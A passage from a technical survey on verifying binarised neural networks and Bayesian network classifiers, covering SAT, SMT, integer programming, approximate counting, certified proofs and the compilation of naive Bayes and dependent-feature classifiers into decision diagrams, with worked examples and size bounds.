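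Their system was between 338 and 2,441 times faster than exact verification of real-valued networks of the same shape, though they took the times for the real-valued networks from an earlier paper. They describe the share of test images proved robust as comparable in most cases. One exception is CIFAR10 with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, where their better network reached 30.5% and the better real-valued network reached 45.9%.

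The same experiments show why a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. When each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the small digit network still classified 80.7% of test images correctly under a standard gradient-based attack, but exact verification showed that it was robust on only 66.4% of test images.

### Integer programming and SMT

An integer program describes the same neuron with two inequalities:

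$$A + G + M \geq 2v, \qquad A + G + M \leq 1 + 2v.$$

If v = 1, the sum must be 2 or 3, and if v = 0, it must be 0 or 1. Integer programming solvers first let the variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy, and then search for whole-number solutions. Here, solving the fractional version does little to narrow down v. When A, G and M are all 0.5, v can be anything from 0.25 to 0.75, and this uncertainty carries over into later layers.

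Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, reduce this uncertainty one layer at a time. If A, G and M are all on in the original input and at most one of them may change, their sum stays at 2 or more, so the program can fix v at 1. Kim and Luedtke also look for pairs of neurons that cannot take certain values together. They cover all the wrong classes in one program, whereas earlier work solved a separate program for each.

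The study tested nine networks for digit recognition, each with two to four hidden layers. Its approach proved robustness to larger changes within the time limit than earlier integer programs could. All five methods compared are integer programs, so the study doesn't show whether the approach now beats SAT solvers. The clearest advantage of the approach is that the user can limit the largest change to any pixel, the sum of all changes, or the Euclidean distance. For 0/1 features, the sum of changes is the Hamming distance.

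Pure SAT encodings can't easily handle partly binarised networks, in which some layers compute on real numbers. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses an *SMT solver*, which combines logical search with arithmetic reasoning. The solver first finds values that satisfy all the linear equations and then repairs any neuron whose output has the wrong sign.

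In their example, a neuron has an input of 1 but an output of −1. The solver changes the output to 1. The next equation requires the network's result to be twice that output, so the solver then changes the result from −2 to 2. If such repairs don't converge, it splits the problem into a case where the neuron's input is negative and a case where it is not. The number of cases can grow exponentially. Real arithmetic also brings back the danger of rounding errors, which Jia and Rinard cite as a reason to prefer fully binarised networks.

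### Estimating a count without a diagram

Baluta and colleagues built a tool called NPAQ that estimates how many inputs have a given property. They show why counts are needed with a three-input network that computes F AND (A OR G), which is the film function with M fixed at 0. An attacker wants the network to reject films with a famous cast. The original network rejects one of the four such films. A first attack changes some weights but not the decision function. A second changes the function to F AND A, which rejects two of the four. All three networks reject at least one film with a famous cast, so a count is needed to see that the second attack worked, because using a solver to check whether any such film is rejected gives the same result for each network.

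The encoding must preserve the count. If the clauses left extra variables such as p and q free, the same input would appear in several solutions. NPAQ therefore counts only distinct settings of the inputs, and Baluta and colleagues prove that their encoding neither loses nor adds an input.

To estimate the count, NPAQ adds random *parity constraints*, each of which requires an odd (or an even) number of variables in a chosen set to be on. Each constraint removes about half the solutions. When few enough remain, a SAT solver lists them all, and NPAQ doubles their number once for each constraint it added.

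The film classifier has 7 positive instances. Requiring exactly one of A and M to be on leaves 4 of them, which doubles to an estimate of 8. Requiring both or neither leaves 3, which gives an estimate of 6. Repeating the procedure with new constraints and taking the median makes a bad estimate unlikely.

The user sets an error ε and a failure probability δ. If N is the true count and r the estimate, the guarantee is

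$$\Pr\left[\frac{N}{1+\varepsilon} \leq r \leq (1+\varepsilon)N\right] \geq 1-\delta.$$

With ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count in at least 80% of runs. This probability depends on the tool's random choices, not on how likely the inputs are in practice. If two networks are compared at these settings, their estimates must differ by a factor of more than 1.8² = 3.24 to establish which has the higher count. Even then, the probability that both estimates are within a factor of 1.8 of their true counts is only guaranteed to be at least 60%.

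Testing random inputs is simpler but fails for rare events. If one input in a trillion is a counterexample, a million random tests will almost certainly find none. NPAQ's relative error doesn't depend on how rare the event is.

It can be slow, however. Baluta and colleagues tested 84 networks with between 6,280 and 51,410 parameters and solved 97.1% of 1,056 counting problems within 24 hours each. They found that two forms of adversarial training, which is meant to make networks more robust, had made them less robust. Zhang and colleagues later compared their exact diagrams with NPAQ.

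### Answers with a checkable proof

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. When a solver reports that no counterexample exists, the user must either trust the solver's code or ask for a proof. Ordinary SAT solvers can record each clause they derive as a proof that a separate program can check. MiniSatCS cannot produce such a proof because it uses whole-neuron constraints, and the standard proof formats have no step for them.

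Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) added the missing step to a proof format and built a solver and checker that support it. If v is off in the neuron that needs two of its three inputs, the solver may derive the clause (¬A ∨ ¬M). To check this clause, the checker sets A and M to on. The neuron then has the two inputs it needs, so v would have to be on, which contradicts v being off. The checker has a formal proof of correctness down to its machine code.

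For an approximate count, the certificate records the number of parity constraints and the solutions that remain under them, and the checker confirms that no others exist. This shows that the counter ran correctly, but its random choices can still put the estimate outside the error bound, with probability at most δ. In both cases the proof starts from the neuron constraints, so the checker would not detect an error in translating the trained weights into them.

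Yang and colleagues used 960 robustness problems from the NPAQ study, 125 of which have no counterexample. The table compares their tools with the alternatives. The approximate counts use ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. Each tool had a time limit of 500 seconds for yes/no questions and 5,000 seconds for counts.

| Task | Whole-neuron constraints | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that no counterexample exists, with a checked proof | 124 of 125 | clauses 77, weighted inequalities 67 |
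| Approximate count, with a checked certificate | 827 of 960 | clauses 41 |
| Approximate count, no certificate | 868 of 960 | clauses 770, weighted inequalities 816 |
| Exact count, no certificate | not offered | clauses 424 |

Certification adds little overhead when the solver handles neurons directly. When neurons are encoded as clauses, certification is nearly unusable for counting, because the certificate has to list the values of all the extra variables. While developing the proof system, the group found a bug in their solver that caused wrong inferences about some neurons whose output was off. They report that it would have been hard to find by conventional testing.

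### Bayesian networks: decisions or probabilities

A Bayesian network with dependent features has no neurons to translate into clauses, so *A SAT-based approach to rigorous verification of Bayesian networks* (Stepka, Gisolfi and Dubrawski, 2024) first compiles the classifier into a decision diagram, using the 2019 compiler of Shih, Choi and Darwiche, and then translates the diagram into clauses. The paper checks if-then rules and a form of monotonicity.

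Compiling alarm, a 37-variable network, took about 220 seconds and produced a diagram of 142 nodes. Each SAT query then took 6.6 seconds on average. An if-then rule doesn't need a SAT query, since the verifier could delete the edges that contradict the rule's condition and check in one pass over the 142 nodes whether the wrong answer is still reachable. Translating the diagram into clauses for a SAT solver is more useful when the classifier is part of a larger system that engineers already describe in logic.

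Their monotonicity check looks for three increasing values of a feature where the decision changes and then changes back, such as a loan approved for poor and wealthy applicants but refused to those with average assets. A feature can shift the decision in either direction and still pass, and a 0/1 feature always passes because it has only two values. The check uses three copies of the model, which should have the same values for every other feature. The published pseudocode requires this only for features that the user has fixed, so a reported violation may compare applicants who also differ in, say, income.

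In a credit-scoring test, Stepka and colleagues trained ten networks and checked each against 11 expert rules. Five networks satisfied none of the rules, and the best satisfied seven. The best network had a test accuracy of 72.3% and one that satisfied no rules had 72.4%, so the difference could not be seen from accuracy.

This method uses only the final decision. *BayesL* (Nicoletti, Hahn and Stoelinga, 2025) presents a language for querying the Bayesian network itself. Users can find the probability of an event, compare it with any threshold, find the most probable explanation of some evidence, and test whether the graph's structure makes two variables independent. They can also check what would happen if an entry in a probability table changed. A decision function alone doesn't contain enough information to answer any of these queries.

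In one of their examples, the probability that an intelligent student gets a high grade in a difficult course rises to 0.9. The query is whether a student with at least a medium grade and a good SAT score would then have a probability of at least 0.7 of getting a strong recommendation letter. The program changes the table entry, rescales the rest of the row so that the whole row still adds up to 1, and adds a node to the network for each condition in the query. Ordinary Bayesian inference then gives a probability of about 0.81, so the answer is yes.

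Nicoletti and colleagues tested networks with 5 to 1,041 variables. The slowest successful query took 152 seconds, and a search for the most probable complete explanation ran out of memory on the largest network. Random sampling can avoid the memory problem, but its answers have only a statistical guarantee.

BayesL cannot express that a property holds for every instance. If the probability of university admission given good test scores is 0.95, that figure is an average over all applicants with good scores, and some of them may still be refused. A verifier can use a compiled diagram to rule out every such refusal, but has to compile a second diagram to check all applicants against a different threshold.

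### A decision guide

A short solver run is a sensible first step for any property of a BNN that must hold for every input, because a single counterexample disproves the property without compiling a diagram. After that, the choice depends on the type of question, the number of questions, the size of the model and whether others must be able to check the answer.

| Need | Starting point | Main limit |
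|---|---|---|
| One or a few yes/no answers about a BNN | SAT solver with whole-neuron constraints | may time out, and each question needs a new search |
| Yes/no answers about thousands of images | the same solver, if the network was trained to be easy to verify; otherwise compare its speed with the cost of a diagram | that training can lower accuracy |
| A yes/no answer about a partly binarised network | SMT solver | many case splits, rounding errors |
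| A limit on total or Euclidean change to the input | integer programming | weak fractional bounds in deep networks |
| A yes/no answer that others can check | the solver and checker of Yang and colleagues | covers the formula, not its derivation from the weights |
| A rough count on a network with tens of thousands of parameters | NPAQ, or the counter of Yang and colleagues if others must check the result | error factor and failure probability |
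| Exact counts, or many different questions about one model or input region | compiled diagram | the diagram may be too large to build |
| Decisions of a Bayesian network classifier on all instances | compiled diagram, with clauses added if it is part of a larger system | compilation time, one threshold per diagram |
| Probabilities, what-if changes or independence in a Bayesian network | BayesL | cannot quantify over all instances |

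## Compiling a naive Bayes classifier into a decision diagram

The naive Bayes classifier is the simplest Bayesian network classifier to compile, because it only adds up the evidence and compares the total with a threshold. In the pregnancy example of Chan and Darwiche, the urine test U misses 27% of pregnancies and comes back positive for 10.7% of women who are not pregnant. These rates are 36% and 10.6% for the blood test B, and 10% and 1% for the scan S. These rates give the following weights of evidence:

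| Test | If positive | If negative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | +1.920 | −1.196 | 3.116 |
| B | +1.798 | −0.910 | 2.708 |
| S | +4.500 | −2.293 | 6.792 |

The prior contributes 1.901, so a woman with three negative results has log-odds of −2.497. Each positive result raises this by the amount in the last column, and the answer is 1 if the total reaches 2.197, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9. With 1 for a positive result and 0 for a negative one, the classifier therefore answers 1 when

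$$3.116\,U + 2.708\,B + 6.792\,S \;\geq\; 4.695.$$

A function of this form is a *linear threshold function*. Here the scan alone is enough, and so are the other two tests together, so the decision function is S OR (U AND B).

Conversely, every linear threshold function of 0/1 features is the decision function of some naive Bayes classifier. For example, suppose 82% of positive films and 18% of negative ones have a famous cast, each of the other three features occurs in 62% of positive films and 38% of negative ones, and the prior probability of a positive film is 0.38. With a threshold of one half, this classifier computes F AND (A OR G OR M). Mathematicians had studied the size of decision diagrams for threshold functions before anyone compiled a classifier, and their results apply directly.

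### Reusing a diagram when the total falls in a known interval

Suppose a diagram has tested the first k features. They affect the answer only through the running total, which is the prior log-odds plus the evidence so far. The remaining features must make up the difference between this total and the threshold. Two partial instances with different running totals leave different amounts to make up, but often the totals are too close for this to change any answer. The running totals that leave the same function of the remaining features always form an interval.

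Chan and Darwiche's algorithm uses these intervals to avoid building the same subdiagram twice. It keeps a list of finished nodes for each depth, together with their intervals. On reaching a new running total, it looks for a node at that depth whose interval contains the total. If there is one, the algorithm links to it. Otherwise it creates a node, follows each value of the next feature in the same way, and then computes the new node's interval from those of its children:

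$$I(\text{node}) = \bigcap_{v} \{\, x : x + w_v \in I(\text{child}_v) \,\}$$

where w_v is the weight of evidence of value v. The recursion ends at the two endpoints, whose intervals are [2.197, ∞) for 1 and (−∞, 2.197) for 0.

With the order U, B, S, and following positive results first, the algorithm builds five nodes.

| Node | Tests | Running total when created | If positive, go to | If negative, go to | Interval |
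|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | U | 1.901 | n2 | n3 | [0.772, 3.479) |
| n2 | B | 3.821 | n4 | n5 | [2.692, 5.399) |
| n3 | B | 0.705 | n5 | n5 | [−1.393, 2.692) |
| n4 | S | 5.619 | 1 | 1 | [4.490, ∞) |
| n5 | S | 2.912 | 1 | 0 | [−2.303, 4.490) |

The algorithm creates n5 for a positive urine test and a negative blood test. A negative urine test and a positive blood test give a running total of 2.503, which lies in the interval of n5, so the algorithm reuses that node. It reuses n5 again when both tests are negative and the total is −0.205. Nodes n3 and n4 each have two edges leading to the same node, so deleting them leaves a reduced diagram with three test nodes.

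The interval at the root is the range of prior log-odds, given earlier as probabilities, that leaves every answer unchanged. Subtracting the prior's 1.901 from the intervals of the root's children gives the same kind of range for the weights of the first test in the order. The weight of a positive urine test can vary from 0.791 to just under 3.498 (from n2), and that of a negative one from −3.294 to just under 0.791 (from n3). A better urine test that misses 10% of pregnancies and has a 5% false positive rate has weights of 2.89 and −2.25, so switching to it would not change any decision. To get these ranges for the blood test, the verifier has to rebuild the diagram with B first.

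*A New Look at BDDs for Pseudo-Boolean Constraints* (Abío, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, 2014) uses the same kind of interval for whole-number weights. In its example, 3x + 2y + 4z ≤ 5 and 30001x + 19999y + 39998z ≤ 50007 are the same function and so have the same diagram. The size of the weights doesn't matter in itself, but a compiler still has to compute the totals precisely enough to put each one on the correct side of the threshold. According to *Interpretability of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Chubarian and Turán, 2020), if the network's probabilities are nonzero and have d bits each, a precision proportional to n × d bits is sufficient. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic may have fewer bits than that, and a rounding error on an instance very close to the threshold would make the diagram disagree with the classifier.

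### Why about 2^(n/2) nodes are enough

The number of nodes at each depth has two upper limits. After k binary features there are only 2^k partial instances, so there can be at most 2^k nodes. The other limit comes from the n − k features that remain. They have 2^(n−k) combinations of values, each of which contributes a fixed amount of evidence. Listed in order of size, these amounts divide the number line into at most 2^(n−k) + 1 intervals. Which combinations get the answer 1 depends only on the interval that contains the evidence still needed, so at most 2^(n−k) + 1 different functions can occur at this depth. The algorithm never builds two nodes for the same function at the same depth, so the number of nodes, including the endpoints, is at most

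$$\sum_{k=0}^{n} \min\left(2^k,\; 2^{\,n-k}+1\right).$$

The first limit is smaller in the upper half of the diagram, and the second is smaller in the lower half. Adding the smaller limit at each level gives a total of at most 3 × 2^(n/2) + n/2 − 2 nodes for even n. For the three pregnancy tests, the sum is 1 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 8, and the algorithm builds 7 nodes, counting the endpoints.

Trying all instances of a 30-feature classifier takes about a billion evaluations, while its diagram has at most 98,317 nodes. With 50 features, the bound rises to about 100 million nodes, which is roughly the practical limit Chan and Darwiche give for the worst case. Compiling a classifier with n features takes time of order n × 2^(n/2), because finding the right interval in a sorted list adds a factor of about n. If features can have up to b values, b replaces 2 in the bounds on both diagram size and running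 time.

The second limit depends on the features being independent given the class. If they aren't, the evidence from a remaining feature can depend on the values of earlier ones, so a single running total no longer determines the function.

### How order and threshold change the size

Chan and Darwiche generated 100 random classifiers for each of several feature counts. At 30 features, the diagrams averaged 66,160 nodes with random feature orders and about 50,100 when the features were sorted by the difference between their two weights. The sorted average is half the upper limit but grows just as fast. Going from 20 to 30 features multiplied the size by 33 and the limit by 32.

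Classifiers trained on real data had smaller diagrams. The table shows the smallest diagram found for each of five datasets among 100 random orders and both sorted orders.

| Dataset | Features | Possible instances | Upper limit on nodes | Smallest diagram found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional votes | 16 | 65,536 | 774 | 396 |
| Heart scans (spect) | 22 | 4 million | 6,153 | 609 |
| Hepatitis | 19 | 2 × 10^10 | 46,794 | 9,644 |
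| Chess endgames (kr-vs-kp) | 36 | 10^11 | 917,488 | 59,905 |
| Mushrooms | 22 | 10^14 | 10^8 | 43,638 |

They attribute the savings partly to probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which are common in the mushroom classifier. A feature value that is impossible for one class determines the classification, whatever the other features are. Building a diagram of about 60,000 nodes took less than five seconds in 2003.

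On these datasets the worst order gave a diagram at most about twice as large as the best. Hosaka, Takenaga and Yajima (1994) show in *On the Size of Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams Representing Threshold Functions* that the difference can be exponential in theory. In their example, the weights 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2^(n/2−1) each occur twice, and the threshold is half the total weight. If the order goes through one complete set of weights before starting the second, the first half of the features can produce 2^(n/2) different partial sums. For each partial sum, some choice of features from the second set brings the total to exactly the threshold. The same choice leaves any smaller partial sum below the threshold, so no two partial sums can share a node. When features of equal weight are next to each other, a constant number of nodes per level is enough, because the function then amounts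 to comparing two binary numbers digit by digit.

Sorting by weight works well in that example and in Chan and Darwiche's experiments, but not always. Takenaga, Nouzoe and Yajima (1996), in *Size and Variable Ordering of OBDDs Representing Threshold Functions*, prove that no rule based only on the ranking of the weights is reliable. It makes little difference whether the heaviest feature comes first or last. Takenaga, Kaneda and Yajima (1996), in *Variable Ordering and the Size of Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams*, report that reversing the order changes the number of nodes by at most n − 1 if the diagram tests every feature on every path. At 30 features, the diagrams from Chan and Darwiche's two sorted orders have about 50,100 nodes each and differ by only 16. Takenaga, Kaneda and Yajima also prove that moving one feature to another position at most doubles the size of a threshold function's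 diagram, whereas it can square the size for Boolean functions in general. This limits how much a program that improves an order one move at a time can enlarge the diagram in a single step.

The decision function and the number of test nodes in the reduced diagram also depend on the threshold. The table shows how both change with the threshold in the university admissions example of Shih and colleagues, while the probabilities stay the same. The features are work experience (W), being a first-time applicant (F), passing the entrance exam (E) and grades (G).

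| Threshold | Decision function | Admitted, out of 16 | Nodes, order W, G, F, E | Nodes, order W, F, E, G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (W AND (F OR E OR G)) OR (G AND (F OR E)) | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.25 | at least two of W, F and G | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | (W AND G) OR (F AND E AND (W OR G)) | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.9 | W AND G | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The exam does not affect the decision at thresholds of 0.25 and 0.9, but it does at 0.1 and 0.5. At a threshold above 0.9971, the highest probability of any applicant, the diagram shrinks to the endpoint 0. All 16 applicants have different probabilities, so raising the threshold from 0 to 1 produces 17 different decision functions. The user usually chooses the threshold for practical reasons, such as the consequences of a wrong admission, rather than to make the diagram smaller, but the diagram's size may change when it is recompiled with a new threshold.

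### Hard cases

Compiling a naive Bayes classifier is NP-hard. Shih and colleagues prove this by reduction from the NP-complete *number partitioning* problem, which asks whether a list of positive integers can be split into two groups with equal sums. They build a classifier with one feature for each number a_i, and set both the prior and the threshold to one half. Each feature adds its a_i to the log-odds if it is on and subtracts it if it is off. Each instance then represents a way of splitting the list, and its log-odds equal the difference between the two groups' sums.

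Flipping all the features reverses the sign of the total, so if no equal split exists, exactly half of the instances have a positive total and get a 1. An equal split gives a total of 0, which also reaches the threshold, so more than half of the instances get a 1 when one exists. (The published proof requires the total to exceed the threshold, so in that case fewer than half do.) For the list 1, 2, 3, five of the eight instances get a 1, because 1 + 2 = 3. For 1, 2, 4, which has no equal split, four of the eight do. Counting these instances on a finished diagram is fast, so a polynomial-time compiler would solve number partitioning in polynomial time.

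Hosaka and colleagues prove that for some threshold functions the diagram itself has to be large, whatever the order of the features. They arrange k² features in a square grid and give each one a weight with exactly two binary digits equal to 1, one for its row and one for its column. The threshold is again half the total weight. By the time a diagram has tested features from half of the rows or half of the columns, there are at least 2^(k/2) different possible partial sums that the remaining features can complete to exactly the threshold. Some level must therefore have at least 2^(√n/2) nodes, where n = k². That is only 32 nodes for 100 features, but about 10^15 for 10,000. Takenaga, Nouzoe and Yajima later raised the lower bound to order n × 2^(c·n^(1−ε)), whose exponent is nearly proportional to n when ε is small.

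Abío and colleagues give a simpler argument, which assumes that NP and coNP differ. If no subset of the weights adds up to K, then "the sum is at most K" and "the sum is at most K − 1" are the same function, and the interval at the root of its diagram contains both K − 1 and K. Recomputing the intervals from the bottom up confirms this in time that depends on the diagram's size. A small diagram would therefore be a short proof that no such subset exists. If NP and coNP differ, some lists of weights have no short proof of this kind, so their diagrams are large in every variable order.

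They also prove that a small diagram always exists when every weight is a power of two. Splitting other weights into powers of two, with a separate copy of the feature for each part, gives a polynomial-size encoding for a SAT solver. This encoding cannot be used for counting, because the diagram also accepts assignments in which copies of the same feature have different values.

All of these hard examples need weights with many digits. When the weights are small whole numbers, few partial sums are possible, so the diagram is small. A compiler for single neurons can exploit this.

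### Diagrams that approximate the classifier

A classifier that has learned its probabilities from data is only approximately right, so a small diagram that disagrees with it on a few instances may be good enough. Chubarian and Turán prove that such a diagram always exists for a naive Bayes classifier and for a tree-augmented one, in which each feature may depend on one other feature as well as on the class. For n binary features, d-bit probabilities and any error ε > 0, their algorithm builds an OBDD whose size and construction time are polynomial in n, d and 1/ε. The OBDD disagrees with the classifier with probability at most ε when instances are drawn from the Bayesian network's own distribution. They give no measured sizes, so it is unknown how the method compares with exact compilation on a real classifier.

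For naive Bayes, the method starts from an exact diagram with one node for every possible running total at each depth. This diagram may be too large to build, but the algorithm never has to build it in full. At a given depth, a higher running total never lowers the probability of ending in 1. Working from the bottom up, the algorithm uses binary search to divide the totals into groups within which this probability varies by a factor of at most 1 + δ. It keeps only the highest total in each group and redirects edges to it. Because the probability grows by a fixed factor from one group to the next, few groups are needed. The errors multiply over n levels, so δ must be of order ε/n.

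The pregnancy diagram can illustrate the effect of such a merger. Suppose that a negative urine test led to n2, which has the higher running total, instead of n3. The diagram would then compute B OR S, and it would be wrong only for a woman whose blood test alone is positive. Her probability of pregnancy is 0.55, below the threshold of 0.9, but the diagram gives her a 1. This combination of results is one of the eight instances, or 12.5%, but the network gives it a probability of only 2.7%. If a clinic's patients don't follow the network's distribution, the error rate there could exceed both figures. The theorem also covers other input distributions, including any in which the features are independent, but the verifier must choose one before building the diagram.

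Whether counts remain reliable depends on how the error is measured. De Colnet and Mengel (2020), in *Lower Bounds for Approximate Knowledge Compilation*, define two standards:

$$\text{weak:}\quad \Pr[f \neq \tilde f\,] \leq \varepsilon \qquad\qquad \text{strong:}\quad \Pr[f \neq \tilde f\,] \leq \varepsilon \cdot \Pr[f = 1]$$

where f is the classifier and f̃ the diagram. If one instance in a million is positive, a diagram that always answers 0 satisfies the weak standard with ε = 0.000001, yet it puts the number of positive instances at zero. Under the strong standard, the probability of a positive answer is correct to within a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. De Colnet and Mengel note that Chubarian and Turán's diagrams meet the strong standard. For a count of instances, the verifier has to build the diagram for the uniform distribution.

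The strong standard limits the error only relative to the total number of positives. If 1% of instances are negative, an error of 2% of the positives is enough to misclassify every negative as positive. The standard also does not limit the relative error within a smaller region, such as the images near a given image or the applicants who match a rule. To count rare counterexamples in such a region, a verifier still needs an exact diagram or an approximation built for that count.

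Some proofs about every instance still hold when the diagram is approximate, because the algorithm only rounds running totals up. The diagram can therefore turn a 0 into a 1 but never a 1 into a 0. If it gives 0 throughout a region, so does the classifier, which can prove that a rejected applicant would still be rejected after any r changes. A 0 from the diagram is also a valid counterexample to a rule that requires a 1, but the verifier must run the classifier on an instance to confirm a 1. To prove that a region contains only positive instances, the verifier can compile the negation of the classifier, which is also a threshold function, and swap the endpoints, so that the diagram's only errors are 0s that should be 1s. A single approximate diagram is not enough for proofs that compare two answers, such as a proof that a feature is irrelevant or that two classifiers are equivalent.

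Approximation doesn't help with every classifier. De Colnet and Mengel prove that some Boolean functions require a d-DNNF circuit of exponential size even for a weak approximation with any fixed error below one half. This bound also applies to OBDDs, which are a special case of d-DNNF circuits. By Chubarian and Turán's theorem, none of these functions is a naive Bayes classifier, so they can only come from models with more complicated interactions between features.

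## Compiling Bayesian network classifiers with dependent features

In the Bayesian network behind the film example, the strength of marketing as evidence depends on whether the cast is famous. Before the classifier reads A and G, a film with marketing has 1.22 times the odds of a film without it if both have a famous cast, and 1.40 times if neither does. The naive Bayes compiler can't handle this because it gives each feature value a fixed weight.

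The dependence comes from two variables, N1 and N2, that are neither features nor the class. The class C points to A and N1. N1 points to G, F and N2, and N2 points to F and M.

| Variable | Probability that it is 1 |
|---|---|
| C | 0.5 |
| A | 0.6 if C = 0, 0.7 if C = 1 |
| N1 | 0.3 if C = 0, 0.9 if C = 1 |
| N2 | 0.3 if N1 = 0, 0.7 if N1 = 1 |
| G | 0.5 if N1 = 0, 0.6 if N1 = 1 |
| M | 0.2 if N2 = 0, 0.9 if N2 = 1 |
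| F | 0.1 if N1 = N2 = 0; 0.8 if only N2 = 1; 0.3 if only N1 = 1; 0.9 if both are 1 |

The class influences G, F and M only through N1. Given the value of N1, these three features provide no further information about the class. The 2019 compiler of Shih and colleagues searches for such bottlenecks and uses them to split the network into smaller classifiers.

A year earlier, Shih and colleagues had solved the case of *latent trees*, in which the class is the root, the features are the leaves and every variable except the class has exactly one parent. Setting all the features on one branch leaves a smaller latent tree with an adjusted prior. Their algorithm always takes the branch with the fewest features, which limits the diagram for n binary features to the order of 2^(3n/4) nodes. If the root's branches have about the same number of features, the bound is 2^(n/2), the same as for naive Bayes.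 The film network is not a latent tree because F has two parents.

### Replacing the network with a smaller one

Suppose the compiler has set some of the features, U, to the values u, and the features V remain. A variable H *splits* the features into U and V if, once the value of H is fixed, V is independent of both U and the class. The compiler can check this from the graph alone, in polynomial time. It then builds a *subclassifier* in four steps:

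1. It cuts the edges into H and makes H a child of the class.
2. It gives H the table P(H | C, u).
3. It gives the class the new prior P(C | u).
4. It deletes every remaining leaf that is not in V and is neither H nor the class.

Theorem 1 states that the subclassifier gives the same answer on every v as the original network gives on u and v together. This follows from writing out the joint probability:

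$$P(c, h, \mathbf{v} \mid \mathbf{u}) = P(c \mid \mathbf{u})\; P(h \mid c, \mathbf{u})\; P(\mathbf{v} \mid h).$$

The subclassifier contains exactly these three factors. In the film network, N1 splits A from the other features. With A = 1, the class prior rises from 0.5 to 0.538, and with A = 0 it falls to 0.429. The table for N1 stays the same because A depends only on the class.

### One cut-off for each subclassifier

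The two film subclassifiers, for A = 1 and A = 0, have the same probabilities P(v | h) and differ only in how they weigh the two values of N1. With a classification threshold t, a subclassifier answers 1 when

$$\sum_h a_h\, P(\mathbf{v} \mid h) \geq 0, \qquad a_h = P(c, h \mid \mathbf{u}) - t\,P(h \mid \mathbf{u}).$$

If a₁ and a₀ are both positive or both negative, the answer is the same for every v and there is nothing left to compile. If a₁ is positive and a₀ negative, the condition becomes

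$$\frac{P(\mathbf{v} \mid H=1)}{P(\mathbf{v} \mid H=0)} \;\geq\; \frac{-a_0}{a_1}.$$

The left side depends only on the remaining features, and the right side is a single number, the cut-off. For A = 1, a₁ is 0.173 and a₀ is −0.135, so the cut-off is 0.78. For A = 0, the values are 0.107 and −0.179, and the cut-off is 1.67. The eight combinations of G, F and M have the following ratios.

| G, F, M | P(G, F, M given N1 = 1) | P(G, F, M given N1 = 0) | Ratio | Answer if A = 1 | Answer if A = 0 |
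|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.070 | 0.255 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.105 | 0.255 | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.042 | 0.090 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.063 | 0.090 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.054 | 0.040 | 1.35 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.081 | 0.040 | 2.025 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.234 | 0.115 | 2.035 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.351 | 0.115 | 3.05 | 1 | 1 |

With A = 1, the answer is 1 for exactly the four combinations with a famous cast, so the subclassifier computes F. Any cut-off above 0.70 and up to 1.35 would give the same function. With A = 0, the combination 0, 1, 0 no longer gives 1, so the subclassifier computes F AND (G OR M). Any cut-off above 1.35 and up to 2.025 would give this function.

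These ranges play the same role as the equivalence intervals of the naive Bayes compiler. Theorem 2 covers subclassifiers that have the same P(v | h) and the same value of H favouring the class, and that each give both answers at least once. Two such subclassifiers have the same decision function exactly when the cut-off of one lies in the interval of the other, so the compiler can look up finished subdiagrams by interval. It keeps separate lists for subclassifiers where H = 1 favours the class and those where H = 0 does, because one kind outputs 1 for low ratios and the other for high ratios.

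The compiler doesn't need the table of ratios. It continues in the same way with G, which N1 also separates from F and M. The ratio for G alone is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 if G = 1 and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 if G = 0. Dividing the old cut-off by the ratio for G gives the cut-off for F and M, whose four ratios are 0.34, 0.58, 1.69 and 2.54.

| A | G | Cut-off for F and M | Interval | Remaining function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
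| 1 | 1 | 0.65 | above 0.58, up to 1.69 | F |
| 1 | 0 | 0.97 | above 0.58, up to 1.69 | F |
| 0 | 1 | 1.39 | above 0.58, up to 1.69 | F |
| 0 | 0 | 2.08 | above 1.69, up to 2.54 | F AND M |

The compiler builds the diagram for F once and reuses it twice. When A = 1, both values of G lead to the same node, so the compiler removes the test of G when it reduces the diagram. This leaves the five nodes given earlier for the order A, G, F, M.

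A node's interval can be computed from its children's intervals. For A = 1, the cut-off divided by 1.2 and the cut-off divided by 0.8 must both be above 0.58 and at most 1.69. The first condition puts the cut-off between 0.70 and 2.025, and the second puts it between 0.47 and 1.35. These ranges overlap from 0.70 to 1.35, which matches the table of ratios.

### Blocks of features

Networks don't always have a bottleneck after every feature, so the compiler uses a *block ordering*. This divides the features into blocks X₁, …, X_m such that, at each boundary between blocks, some binary variable splits the features. Inside a block, the compiler tries all combinations of values, as in a decision tree, and it merges subclassifiers only at the end of the block. The film network has four blocks of one feature each. N1 splits the features after A and after G, and N2 splits them after F.

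A greedy procedure finds an ordering by repeatedly picking the variable that cuts off the smallest next block. It takes O(n⁴) time for n features, which is negligible compared with the rest of the compilation.

Let p_i be the number of features in block i, and s(i, j) the number in blocks i to j together. The *width* of a block ordering is

$$w = \max_i \left[\, p_i + \min\big(s(1, i-1),\; s(i, m)\big) \right].$$

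The minimum arises for the same reason as the two limits for naive Bayes. At the start of block i there are at most 2^s(1,i−1) partial instances, and the remaining features can distinguish only about 2^s(i,m) cut-offs. The compiler then expands a tree over the p_i features of the block from each surviving subclassifier, which adds p_i to the exponent. Shih (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers*, a master's thesis with the full proofs, gives the exponent as the product of p_i and the minimum instead of their sum. However, the thesis also reports a width of 23 for a classifier with one block of 18 features and six single features, which only the sum can give (18 + 5).

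By Theorem 3, the diagram has O(2^w) nodes and the compiler builds it in time

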